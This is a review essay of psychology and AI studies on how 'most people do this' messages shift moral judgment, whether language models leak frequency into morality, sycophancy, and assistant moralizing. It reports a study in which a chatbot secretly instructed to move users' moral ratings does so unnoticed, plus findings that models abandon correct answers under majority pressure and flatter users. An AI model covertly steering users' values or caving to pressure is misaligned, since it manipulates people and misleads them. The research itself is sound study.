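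Participants in Lindström and colleagues' experiments did not judge behavior only by how common it was, since they still rated generosity above selfishness. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found something similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Participants mainly punished partners who had betrayed them, even when most players betrayed, though they punished betrayal more when most players cooperated.

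Surveys suggest that the association is widespread. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* analyzed the answers of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviors, including cheating on taxes and casual sex. People who thought a behavior was more frequent tended to think it more justified, though the survey can't show which belief came first.

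Whose behavior is common also matters. In *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, Goldring and Heiphetz asked participants to predict a fictional character's moral judgments. Participants expected the character to see a behavior as moral if it was common in the character's own group, but what another group did made no difference to their predictions. If people reason as these participants expected, "most people in your situation do this" should reassure a user more than a national average, and an assistant that knows the user's age, job and city can easily phrase a statistic that way.

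### When frequency messages change conduct

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona were taking an estimated ton or more of fossilized wood a month. The park's signs warned that its heritage was "being vandalised every day". In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected that such warnings backfire, because people who read how bad a problem is also learn how many others are causing it.

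Over five weekends, the researchers placed signs at the start of three paths, laid out 20 pieces of wood along each path for two hours at a time, and counted how many disappeared. They rotated four messages on the signs. In total, 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it.

| Message on the sign | Pieces taken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 19 of 240 | 7.9% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.0% |
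| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.3% |
| Please don't remove the wood from the park | 5 of 300 | 1.7% |

Visitors took almost five times as large a share of the wood when a sign described past thefts as when a sign asked them not to remove any. But the experiment involved only a few dozen stolen pieces. The statistical tests treat each piece as a separate event, although one visitor could have taken several, so they probably overstate how certain the result is. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could be chance. Of the four signs, the one about past thefts was followed by the highest rate of theft, but the paper reports no results for a path without a sign, so it doesn't show whether that sign made anyone steal who otherwise wouldn't have.

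A similar study in California did include paths without signs. According to the summary in Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, 30.9% of hikers in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks left the trail when there was no sign. A sign saying that many past visitors had left the paths and changed the vegetation reduced this to 18.7%, and a plain request not to leave the path reduced it to 5%. As in Arizona, the plain request worked better than the frequency message, but the frequency message worked better than no sign. Hikers may have taken the mention of damage as disapproval.

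The claim that "many" visitors had taken wood was also misleading, because Cialdini and colleagues put the share who steal it at under 5%. That still adds up to a lot of wood in a park with about a million visitors a year. An assistant can mislead in the same way by saying that "millions of people" do something, since 1% of the US population is more than three million people.

The park kept its signs because visitors had told rangers that hearing how much was being stolen would make them less likely to steal, and officials trusted the interviews over the experiment. But people seem to be poor judges of what influences them. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about what other people did predicted their behavior better than the other beliefs in the survey, yet respondents rated them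 as the least important influence on their decisions. The small changes in intention that Deutchman and colleagues recorded may therefore understate how much people's behavior would change.

For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California. They left a note on each door with the household's recent electricity use, the neighborhood average and some tips for saving energy. On half of the notes they also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more.

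When households saw only the neighborhood average, without a face, heavy users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but light users increased theirs by 0.89, or about 9%. Nobody had suggested that light users should use more; they had only learned that their neighbors did. Among light users who also received a happy face, the increase was 0.24, small enough to be due to chance. Heavy users who received a sad face cut their use by 1.72, though this was not reliably better than the result with the average alone.

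Households that use little electricity in one fortnight tend to use more in the next, so some of the rise would have happened without any note on the door. The fairest test compares light users who got an approving face with those who didn't. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the gap between the two groups could have been chance in the first week (0.65 kilowatt-hours a day) but probably wasn't over the next three weeks (0.88). The evidence that a mark of approval cancels the unwanted effect is therefore reasonably good, but weaker than the study's reputation suggests.

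Real-world campaigns have had mixed results. In 2002, nearly half of 746 American colleges in a survey were trying to reduce binge drinking by telling students how little their peers really drank. Schultz and colleagues cite some studies in which this worked, others in which it changed little, and a few in which drinking or students' misperceptions of it got worse. They suggest that a poster saying most students have "four or fewer" drinks at a party makes abstaining seem odd to a student who doesn't drink.

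### Three routes from common to acceptable

An assistant can treat what is common as acceptable without using the word "acceptable", even if the underlying model doesn't confuse the two ideas. One way to check an answer is to delete everything about frequency and see whether any reason for the permission remains. "Most people leave early on Fridays, and your contract lets you" passes, because the contract is a reason. An assistant that gives someone a figure they asked for isn't treating common as acceptable either, unless something else in the answer suggests approval.

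A statement about frequency most obviously sounds like permission when it is worded as reassurance. Suppose a user admits to having read a partner's messages and asks whether that was bad, and the assistant replies that it's totally normal and lots of people do it, without mentioning the partner's privacy. The reply is literally about how often people snoop, but the user will hear forgiveness, and perhaps permission to do it again.

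Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose labels. Scharding and Warren give the example of "prosocial behavior", a term that became popular in workplace research in the 1980s. Researchers later realized that it covered some conduct that helps corruption spread, such as accounting fraud, and had to introduce a separate category of unethical prosocial behavior. The label had made the conduct sound good before anyone had checked whether it was. Scharding and Warren also argue that telling people what others do only gets them to copy it, and that the change won't last unless it makes them think about the moral question. The claim that the change won't last is less secure, since Schultz and colleagues still found effects four weeks after their first note.

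An assistant can also use an average as its recommendation. Suppose a landlord asks how much of a departing tenant's deposit to keep, and the assistant drafts a letter that keeps the percentage landlords typically keep. The assistant doesn't write that this amount is fair, and it may not be, because a fair amount depends on what the tenant damaged. The energy study suggests that giving an average is risky even when the assistant offers it only as background. Light users increased their use toward their neighbors' average even though the note also included tips for using less.

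Lastly, an assistant may give views space according to their popularity. Suppose a user asks whether a daughter who lives near her aging parents owes them more care than her brothers do. The assistant spends three paragraphs on the view that she does, because that view is more popular, and one sentence on the objection that her brothers are leaving the work to her. This example involves a common opinion rather than a common act, but the user may still think the longer case is the stronger one.

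*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verdict's popularity can sway people's moral judgments even when they see no arguments. The researchers took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with their verdict, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again. Participants who saw the Reddit split changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in the control group. The more Reddit users disagreed with them, the more likely they were to waver.

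Wavering can be reasonable, because if hundreds of people considered the same story and reached the opposite verdict, that is some reason to think again. But Chen and colleagues' participants knew they were looking at a vote. A user who reads three paragraphs on one side and a sentence on the other can't tell whether the assistant is reporting how many people hold each view or how good the arguments are. The experiment did not test differences in length, so we can only guess how much they matter.

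### Chatbots can change users' moral views

If people ignored what chatbots told them about morality, none of this would matter much. Three recent experiments suggest that they don't.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. When the advice was labeled as ChatGPT's and came with an argument, 70% of those advised in favor said pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised against. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, not reliably different from those with it. Advice attributed to an unnamed moral advisor had about the same effect. The May 2023 experiment used answers ChatGPT gave in December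 2022, and according to the paper, ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma. The finding that people follow advice given without an argument may well still hold for later versions.

In *ChatGPT's advice*, participants saw a single fixed answer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong talk with a chatbot for five minutes about each of four scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants first rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9. The chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. On average, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, while high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Participants also rated other scenarios before and after chatting about neutral topics such as cats and dogs, and those ratings stayed the same.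 They found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they did not notice its aim.

The changes were still there two weeks later, but that finding is less certain. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, ordinary drift toward the middle would look like persuasion. The researchers found no such drift during the five-minute chats, but by the follow-up, high ratings had also fallen for scenarios the chatbot never discussed.

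Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 124 people to one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as not harming an innocent person even for a good cause, and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome. After discussing 20 dilemmas, each group leaned further toward its own chatbot's way of thinking. The groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to outcomes. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, still substantial. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which was associated with lower support for 10 of 11 proposed policies, from mandatory vaccination to legal euthanasia. The chatbot had not been told to discuss these policies.

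None of these experiments told participants how common an act was. Teng and colleagues' chatbot was given mitigating factors to raise, including the person's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone, but not frequency. The chatbots also recommended an answer or argued for one, which is more than an assistant does when it mentions that most people do something. The dilemmas were not the participants' own, so the results don't show whether a chatbot can change how people judge their own conduct or what they do next. Still, in Krügel and colleagues' study, a bare recommendation shifted participants' judgments as much as a reasoned one, so a passing "that's totally normal" may have an effect even if the assistant doesn't argue that the act is fine.

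## Whether language models mix up the common and the right

People who hear that an act is common tend to infer that others approve of it, and sometimes that it is right. Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up the same habit. The sign to look for is leakage, which means that a model's answer to one question changes when only facts relevant to a different question have changed.

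If a model estimates that 38% of drivers read texts at the wheel and a user tells it the figure is 60%, the model should raise its estimate, but its judgment of whether the behavior is wrong should barely change. Moral judgments can also distort estimates of how common something is. A vivid account of a texting driver killing a cyclist is not evidence that fewer drivers read texts, so it should not lower the model's estimate.

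### Three questions about the same crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenes in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes were assault, fraud and burglary at four levels of severity, from padding a travel claim by $20 to beating a person until bones broke. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Each scene ended with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. With several wordings of each crime and relationship, there were 1,296 prompts.

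On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting was right, and about as often that they would do so. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. These predictions fell steeply as the relationship between the offender and the witness got closer, while the answers about what was right changed little. When the offender was a best friend burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right because friendship shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that people don't report in that situation because loyalty often wins.

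These models clearly distinguish "Do people do this?" from "Is this right?" Their own choices followed their moral answers rather than their predictions of human behavior. The paper calls this an inconsistency that could lead to serious misalignment once companies deploy such models, since their advice may feel detached from how people actually act.

The models' behavior here seems right. A chatbot has no best friend, so its answer to "Do you report it?" matters mainly as a hint of what it would advise. Someone who asks for advice about a friend who burgles houses probably already knows that many people would keep quiet. If the advice followed the prediction, the model would be treating what is common as acceptable. It isn't inconsistent for a doctor to expect most patients to stop taking their pills early and still tell them to finish the course.

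The paper's better argument is that loyalty may matter morally. It cites traditions in which a person's duties depend on role and relationship, including the Indian idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or context-specific duty. Someone who doesn't report a parent for padding a travel claim by $20 may be doing nothing wrong. If so, and a model's answer is that this is wrong, the mistake is in its moral judgment. Moving its advice closer to what most people do would correct that mistake only by luck, and would make the advice worse wherever people keep quiet out of fear.

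The models might not disagree. Anyone who thinks reporting is permissible can answer yes to "Is it right to report it?", even if they think staying quiet is permissible too. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that the models treat turning in a parent as a duty.

The study also doesn't show whether the predictions were accurate. For 80 of the scenes, four people judged whether someone *should* report the crime, and the models' answers matched theirs fairly well. But no one collected data on whether witnesses do report such crimes, and the prompts didn't name a country or any other group to make predictions about.

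The six models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, and newer models have superseded all of them. Results for four versions of OLMo, a smaller open model, are less consistent. In one version, the rate of reporting was 58% in its moral answers but 75% in its predictions of what people would do. In two others, the rate for the model's own choices (61% and 53%) fell between the rates for its moral answers (77% and 84%) and its predictions (13% and 11%). The paper suggests that post-training may push models toward "should" answers, but all four versions had already been post-trained, so comparing them can't show how they answered beforehand.

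Language models can usually give a moral answer to a question about burglary. They are more likely to recommend whatever is average when they lack such an answer. Suppose a woman asks an assistant what salary to request, in an occupation where women earn less than men. If the assistant starts from what women in that job typically earn, it will suggest a lower figure than it would to a man with the same experience. The only reason for the lower figure is that other women are paid less, which is a poor reason for her to ask for less. Changing only the applicant's sex and comparing the two figures would expose the problem.

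### When most respondents chose the other answer

Unlike the whistleblower prompts, those in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) included claims about what other people thought. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios labelled with the supposedly correct answers. Before each question, they placed a note saying, without giving a reason, that experts or a large number of respondents had picked a particular option. The wording of the strongest majority note included "an overwhelming, near-unanimous consensus of respondents". The researchers varied the note's source, strength and direction, as well as the model's general instructions, and collected 972,000 responses.

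When a strong note contradicted a model's first answer to a moral question, the model changed its answer about 37% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o switched in 10 to 15% of cases, while GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-3B switched in more than 60%.

Kim and Flanigan point out that switching is not always bad, because a model should accept a correction when its first answer was wrong. They therefore measure two rates. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when the note favors the right option. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially right answers that it abandons when the note favors the wrong option. Their main measure is the ratio of the two:

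A = BCR ÷ HCR

A model that follows good notes more often than bad ones has an A above 1, and a model that follows both equally has an A of 1.

| Questions and strong notes | BCR | HCR | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, both kinds of note | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral, both kinds of note | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |
| Factual, majority notes only | 40.4% | 26.8% | 1.51 |
| Moral, majority notes only | 34.6% | 34.3% | 1.01 |
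| Moral, expert notes only | 38.8% | 40.2% | 0.96 |

The figures of 1.58 and 1.04 are averages of the nine models' separate ratios, so they differ from the ratios calculated from the percentages beside them. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish helpful pressure from harmful pressure on factual questions, but cannot on moral ones. Even on factual questions the results were uneven, since three of the nine models had an A below 1.

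The moral half has a more serious problem because the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time before the models saw any note, about the same as chance. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, lower than the tiny Llama-3.2-1B at 53.4%. With accuracy this low, an A close to 1 may not measure how models handle moral pressure at all.

Both rates count the same event, in which a model gives an answer, reads a note in favor of the other option, and switches. The only difference is which questions they count. HCR uses the questions where the first answer matched the label, and BCR uses those where it didn't. The model never sees the label. If its behavior is unrelated to the labels, sorting the questions this way is like sorting them into two piles by tossing a coin, and the model will switch about equally often in each pile:

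P(switch, given a first answer that matches the label) = P(switch, given one that doesn't)

BCR then equals HCR, and A equals 1. This would happen even if the model weighed every note with great moral insight, as long as the labels didn't reflect that insight.

To check whether ambiguous questions could explain their result, Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. A was still close to 1, at 0.94. But their published counts imply that these shared answers matched the labels only 51% of the time. The models agreed this strongly on about two thirds of the moral questions, far more than independent guessing would produce, so their answers were not random guesses. The models may all have tended to pick whichever option came first, or some labels may have lost their meaning when the researchers turned the scenarios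 into two-option questions. Kim and Flanigan say they use the labels as a working reference and not as moral truth. That is reasonable, but A is informative only if the labels have some connection to what the models are judging.

This objection doesn't affect the switching rate, which doesn't depend on the labels. When told only that most respondents had chosen differently, models reversed about a third of their moral answers. The weakness may not be specific to morality. If we count every switch regardless of the labels, models reversed roughly 34% of factual answers and 37% of moral ones in response to strong notes. Kim and Flanigan write that misleading notes did more damage to moral answers than to factual ones in all nine models, but their table shows the opposite for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B.

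A model that switches its answer after a majority note also isn't clearly mistaking what is common for what is right. The notes reported which answer people thought correct, which is closer to social approval than to common practice, and none included how many people do the thing in question. Switching can be reasonable, as it was with the Reddit verdicts in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but these notes gave little reason to switch because they didn't identify the respondents or include their reasons.

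Some models did infer that a popular option was permissible. In one condition, Kim and Flanigan asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, and one model wrote that staying up late to help a boss is "commonly accepted in professional settings, suggesting it is morally acceptable", although the note had mentioned only which option respondents picked. Reasoning generally made the models more compliant, raising the switching rate on moral questions from 37% to about 51%. When GPT-4o could reason at length, expert notes made it abandon 56% of the moral answers that had matched the labels, compared with 10% when it answered directly. An instruction not to conform to outside consensus without evidence cut the average switching rate to about 17%. A barely changed in either condition, as the symmetry argument predicts.

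The nine models, which also included Mistral-24B and two sizes of Qwen3, are no longer current. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though these too have successors. Using a method that needs no labels, they recorded each model's position on 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed it an argument for a different position. The models typically moved 30 to 50% of the way toward a position one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24% of the way toward one at least four points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not adopt the distant position in any of 157 trials.

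In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, each model discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself that had been told to take particular positions. The more capable models kept their positions when a majority opposed them but changed them when all three copies did. Newer models can therefore still be swayed on moral questions by how many others disagree, but they weren't responding to the number alone, because the copies also gave arguments. A direct test of leakage would vary only how many people do the act.

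### From the ideal to the typical

Values can also affect answers that are supposed to be factual. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model has to come up with a figure, the figure drifts from the statistical average toward what the model treats as ideal. To test this, they asked a model about the same quantity in three separate conversations. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and simply the number of hours a person watches. They call the last answer a sample, and they checked whether it fell on the ideal side of the average the model gave.

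An early version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), asked GPT-4 for the first number that came to mind for each of 36 quantities. Some of these samples were very odd. For daily calories, GPT-4 gave an average of 2,400, an ideal of 2,000 and a sample of 3.7. Its samples for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam and the percentage who drop out of school were also close to 3. GPT-4 seems to have often named a small number regardless of the question. Since its ideal was usually zero or at least below the average, a small number would tend to fall on the same side of the average as the ideal anyway, and 24 of the 36 samples did.

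The larger experiment replaced this prompt with the plain question about how many hours a person watches, and covered 500 quantities. The researchers set aside those where the prompt failed or the average and the ideal were identical. Of the remaining 444 samples, 304 (68%) fell on the ideal side, compared with the half expected by chance. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the strange numbers, but a secondary one does. An April 2025 version of the paper still had the table with 3.7 calories in an appendix, and Sivaprasad and colleagues used that table to calculate that the pull toward the ideal in GPT-4 was unrelated to the pull in people (a correlation of −0.02). The team's online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), still lists a clash between human and model ideals among its three main findings. We should give that claim little weight until someone repeats the comparison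 with sensible samples.

The researchers also compared five Llama models before and after post-training. The table shows how often each model's sample fell on the ideal side of its average.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Only the smallest model before post-training was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most of the lean toward the ideal was already present in models trained only to predict text, and post-training strengthened it in every pair. Larger models tended to lean more strongly. All of these models are now old, as are GPT-4 and the versions of Claude and Mistral the team tested, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

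At least some of the drift has an innocent explanation, because many of the quantities are lopsided, with most people below the average and a few far above it. Most drivers get no parking tickets in a given year, but a few get several, so the average is above zero. If a model answers zero, it describes the typical driver correctly, but the method counts the answer as drift toward the ideal, because the ideal is also zero. The same could be true of lies, drinks and minutes spent waiting on the phone. Comparing samples with the average therefore can't show whether a model's answers are shifted toward the ideal or describe the typical person.

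*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) points to a mechanism that could add to this drift. According to the paper, instruction-tuned models can describe how a quantity varies, but their individual answers collapse instead of varying in the same way. If a model always names the most common value, its answer will fall below the average for a quantity skewed by a few high values, even if ideals have no influence on it. This can't fully explain the drift, because the paper traces the collapse to post-training and the Llama models drifted before post-training.

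Sivaprasad and colleagues' best evidence comes from a made-up hobby called "glubbing", because the researchers controlled the numbers. They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, spread evenly around a mean of about 45, with a health grade next to each figure. They asked it for the first number of hours that came to mind. GPT-4's answers averaged 46 when more glubbing earned better grades and 31 when less glubbing did. The researchers repeated this with five higher ranges of hours, and each time GPT-4 gave a higher number when more glubbing was supposed to be better.

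This is leakage in the strict sense, because the grades indicate only what is healthy, not how much people glub. But it appeared only when the question was loose. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours, its answers were close to the true average regardless of whether the grades favored more or fewer hours. In a 2020 experiment with 1,200 human participants, the first number that came to mind also shifted toward the healthy end, away from the participants' own estimates of the average.

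A user who asks a loose question like "How much do people normally drink at a party?" might get a figure between what people drink and what they should. An assistant can reduce this risk by answering a more exact question, such as what share of a particular group has more than four drinks. Telling a model to ignore the ideal is less reliable. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports that such instructions did not fully remove the pull toward the ideal, and advises anyone who needs real-world statistics to correct for it separately.

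The team also found this pull toward the ideal in judgments of what is typical. GPT-4 rated short descriptions of, for example, high-school teachers and grandmothers on how average they were, how ideal they were and how well they represented the category. In 39 of 46 cases, the rating for representing the category differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal. Some of this comes from the wording, because one of the questions used to measure representativeness was whether the description was a "good example", and "good" can be read as a judgment of quality. Assistants face the same ambiguity when someone asks what a normal grandmother is like.

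The most worrying application is medical. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate a patient's recovery time in weeks for 35 different sets of symptoms. GPT-4 also gave an average and an ideal recovery time for each set. In 26 of the 35, its estimate differed from its average in the direction of its ideal, which was usually shorter. A hospital that planned around such estimates could run out of beds. But the study didn't compare GPT-4's numbers with patient records, so we don't know whether the estimates were too short or the averages too long.

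### Good deeds and expensive watches

Moral content can affect a model's answers even when the question isn't about morality. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and wrote four versions of a sentence about each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. They then asked people and models to rate the grammar. The correlation between people's moral and grammatical ratings was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the smaller Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for drought-stricken villages.

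In a second test, the researchers mentioned an unrelated object in each sentence, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked models how much the object was worth. Ratings from Qwen2.5 7B correlated far more strongly with the goodness of the deed (0.73) than with the object's retail price (at most 0.30). GPT-5.4 nano did better, with a correlation of about 0.6 with price, but its ratings still had a correlation of 0.46 with the goodness of the deed. The grammar effect appeared mainly in models whose weights anyone can download, while the price effect also appeared in closed models from OpenAI and Google.

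The grammar result is more convincing, because the researchers have human ratings to compare it with. For prices, they compared the models only with what shops charge, so the study doesn't rule out that people would also value a clock less after picturing it next to someone selling fake cancer drugs.

Cho and colleagues also looked for the cause inside some of the open models. They compared a model's internal activity on sentences about good deeds with its activity on sentences about bad ones to find a direction in that activity corresponding to moral goodness. They then reversed the activity along this direction while the model was rating prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between rated and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral information had been interfering. Removing the activity instead of reversing it did not work reliably, and the researchers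 don't know why. The overlap was present before and after post-training. The researchers suspect that it begins with the word "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and bargains.

Moral content affected the models' ratings of grammar and price, but bad grammar and cheap objects hardly affected their moral ratings. The study did not measure how common anything was, so it can't show that a model will underestimate how many people do something bad. GPT-4's estimates in the 2024 version of Sivaprasad and colleagues' work aren't consistently low. It estimated that 67% of students cheat on an exam, while people in the 2020 study guessed 33% for high-school students. For driving drunk, it estimated about 1% and people guessed 11%.

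## Moralizing, and when an unrequested moral remark is justified

A model may keep its estimate of how many people cheat separate from its opinion of cheating, but it can still answer badly by giving that opinion to someone who wanted only the estimate.

### What counts as moralizing

Moralizing is judging someone morally when they did not ask for it, or out of proportion to what is at stake. An assistant moralizes if it lectures a driver who asked only for a number. Even when asked for a judgment, such as whether it was wrong to take a colleague's pen, it moralizes if it replies with four paragraphs on respect for property.

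Philosophers usually treat "moralizing" as an accusation. Julia Driver, in *Moralism* (2005), defines moralism as the illicit introduction of moral considerations, so by that definition moralizing is always wrong. The definition above leaves open whether it is wrong. For example, a guest is right to tell a drunk friend not to drive home, even though the friend didn't ask for a judgment.

Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke describe a related fault in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016). Grandstanders use moral talk to make others think well of them, and one way they do this is by insisting there is a moral problem where there isn't one. People can also moralize out of sincere concern, without grandstanding. A language model probably doesn't care about its reputation, but the company that trains it does. A warning included mainly to make the company look responsible in a screenshot is close to grandstanding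 by the company.

Answering a moral question is not moralizing, as long as the answer is proportionate. Giving a safety warning or stating what the law forbids or requires is not moralizing either. But a warning can become moralizing when it tells the person nothing new. If a smoker asks where to buy rolling papers and the assistant warns about lung cancer, the smoker learns nothing and will reasonably take the warning as disapproval.

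Suppose someone asks an assistant "How common is cheating on a partner?" and gives no other details. The table judges four possible replies.

| Reply | Is it moralizing? |
|---|---|
| A survey estimate, with the country and what the survey counted as cheating | No |
| The estimate, and a note that adultery is a crime in some places | No, but the person may have no use for the note |
| The estimate, and "Cheating is a betrayal, and you should be honest with your partner" | Yes, because the person asked for a number and hasn't mentioned cheating on anyone |
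| No estimate, and "Trust is the foundation of a healthy relationship. It may be worth reflecting on why you're asking" | Yes, and it also withholds the answer |

The legal note is a borderline case. One test is whether the assistant adds legal notes to similar but morally neutral questions. If it doesn't mention inheritance law when people ask how common remarriage is, the note about adultery is probably there to express disapproval. The reply about trust is the worst of the four, although it's gently worded and doesn't contain "should" or "wrong".

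### Reasons to leave the remark out

Someone who asks an AI assistant about cheating may be a student, a novelist, a person planning an affair or a person whose partner has just confessed to one. An assistant that knows only the question has to give them all much the same reply. If one in twenty is planning an affair, a moral remark meant for that person also reaches the other nineteen, who may include a woman whose husband cheated on her and who is now told to be honest with him.

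A critic can be right about a wrong and still lack the standing to condemn it. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen discusses people who lose that standing because they have done the same thing or share responsibility for it. Other philosophers add that some wrongs are none of the critic's business. An AI assistant can hardly be a hypocrite about adultery, since it is not married, but a stranger's marriage is not obviously its business either. It also hears only one side of the story, often in a couple of sentences. But lack of standing is a better objection to blaming people than to informing them. A passerby who has no business blaming a couple for how they argue can still tell them that their toddler has wandered toward the road.

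Criticism can also provoke resistance. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 Americans to imagine themselves in everyday situations and tell a chatbot what they planned to do. In one situation, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now intended to order a large fast-food meal. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, then corrected them in one of three styles. The blunt version told them what they should not do and what they should do instead, while the polite version suggested an alternative. The third version blurted out disapproval, with an "um" or an "oh", and then rephrased it more tactfully.

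| Average rating (1 to 7) or share of answers | Blunt | Polite | Slip of the tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would not reconsider the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Average anger was well below the middle of the scale for every style, but blunt criticism mostly failed, and it backfired with some participants. One wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Another, who had met the slip-of-the-tongue version, complained, "I did not need a lesson on spending". Some participants, though, found the polite chatbot bland and easy to ignore.

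The study can't show that saying nothing would have worked better, because every participant received a correction. The blunt messages also gave no reasons, so participants may have disliked taking orders more than being judged. The shares in the last two rows count each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Most of the situations involved little that people would call moral. The personal ones were about diet, sleep and money, and the others were about travel, saving water and civic activities such as voting. Blunt criticism was less persuasive in these other situations (2.39) than in the personal ones (2.84), which may mean that people resist criticism more when it concerns their duties to others. The situations also described participants as already knowing what they were supposed to do, so the chatbot was telling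 them nothing new, and a remark is least useful then.

### Reasons to include it

The person an act would harm is usually absent from the conversation. Suppose the user who asks how common cheating is adds that he caught syphilis during an affair, is still sleeping with his wife and hasn't told her. A reply that gave only a percentage would be accurate but appalling, because his wife could catch the infection and can't protect herself from a risk she doesn't know about. The assistant shouldn't ignore her just because he didn't ask for an opinion.

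Sometimes the person has overlooked something. A user who wants help posting a friend's funny message to a work group may not have noticed that the screenshot also shows the friend's diagnosis. The assistant can point this out in one sentence without judging the user, who will almost certainly see why it matters.

People can also take silence as approval, and language models tend strongly to go along with users. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), later revised as *ELEPHANT* (2026), introduced a test of this tendency. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model agreed with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. People who want advice seldom make claims that anyone can look up, so the paper uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. It defines social sycophancy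 as excessive protection of the user's face, whether by affirming the user or by avoiding a correction the user needs.

The 2025 version uses 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with replies from people and from eight models. GPT-4o labeled all the replies. In a sample, its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

| What the reply does | Models | People |
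|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges, or suggests instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
| Offers only ways of coping that leave the situation unchanged | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

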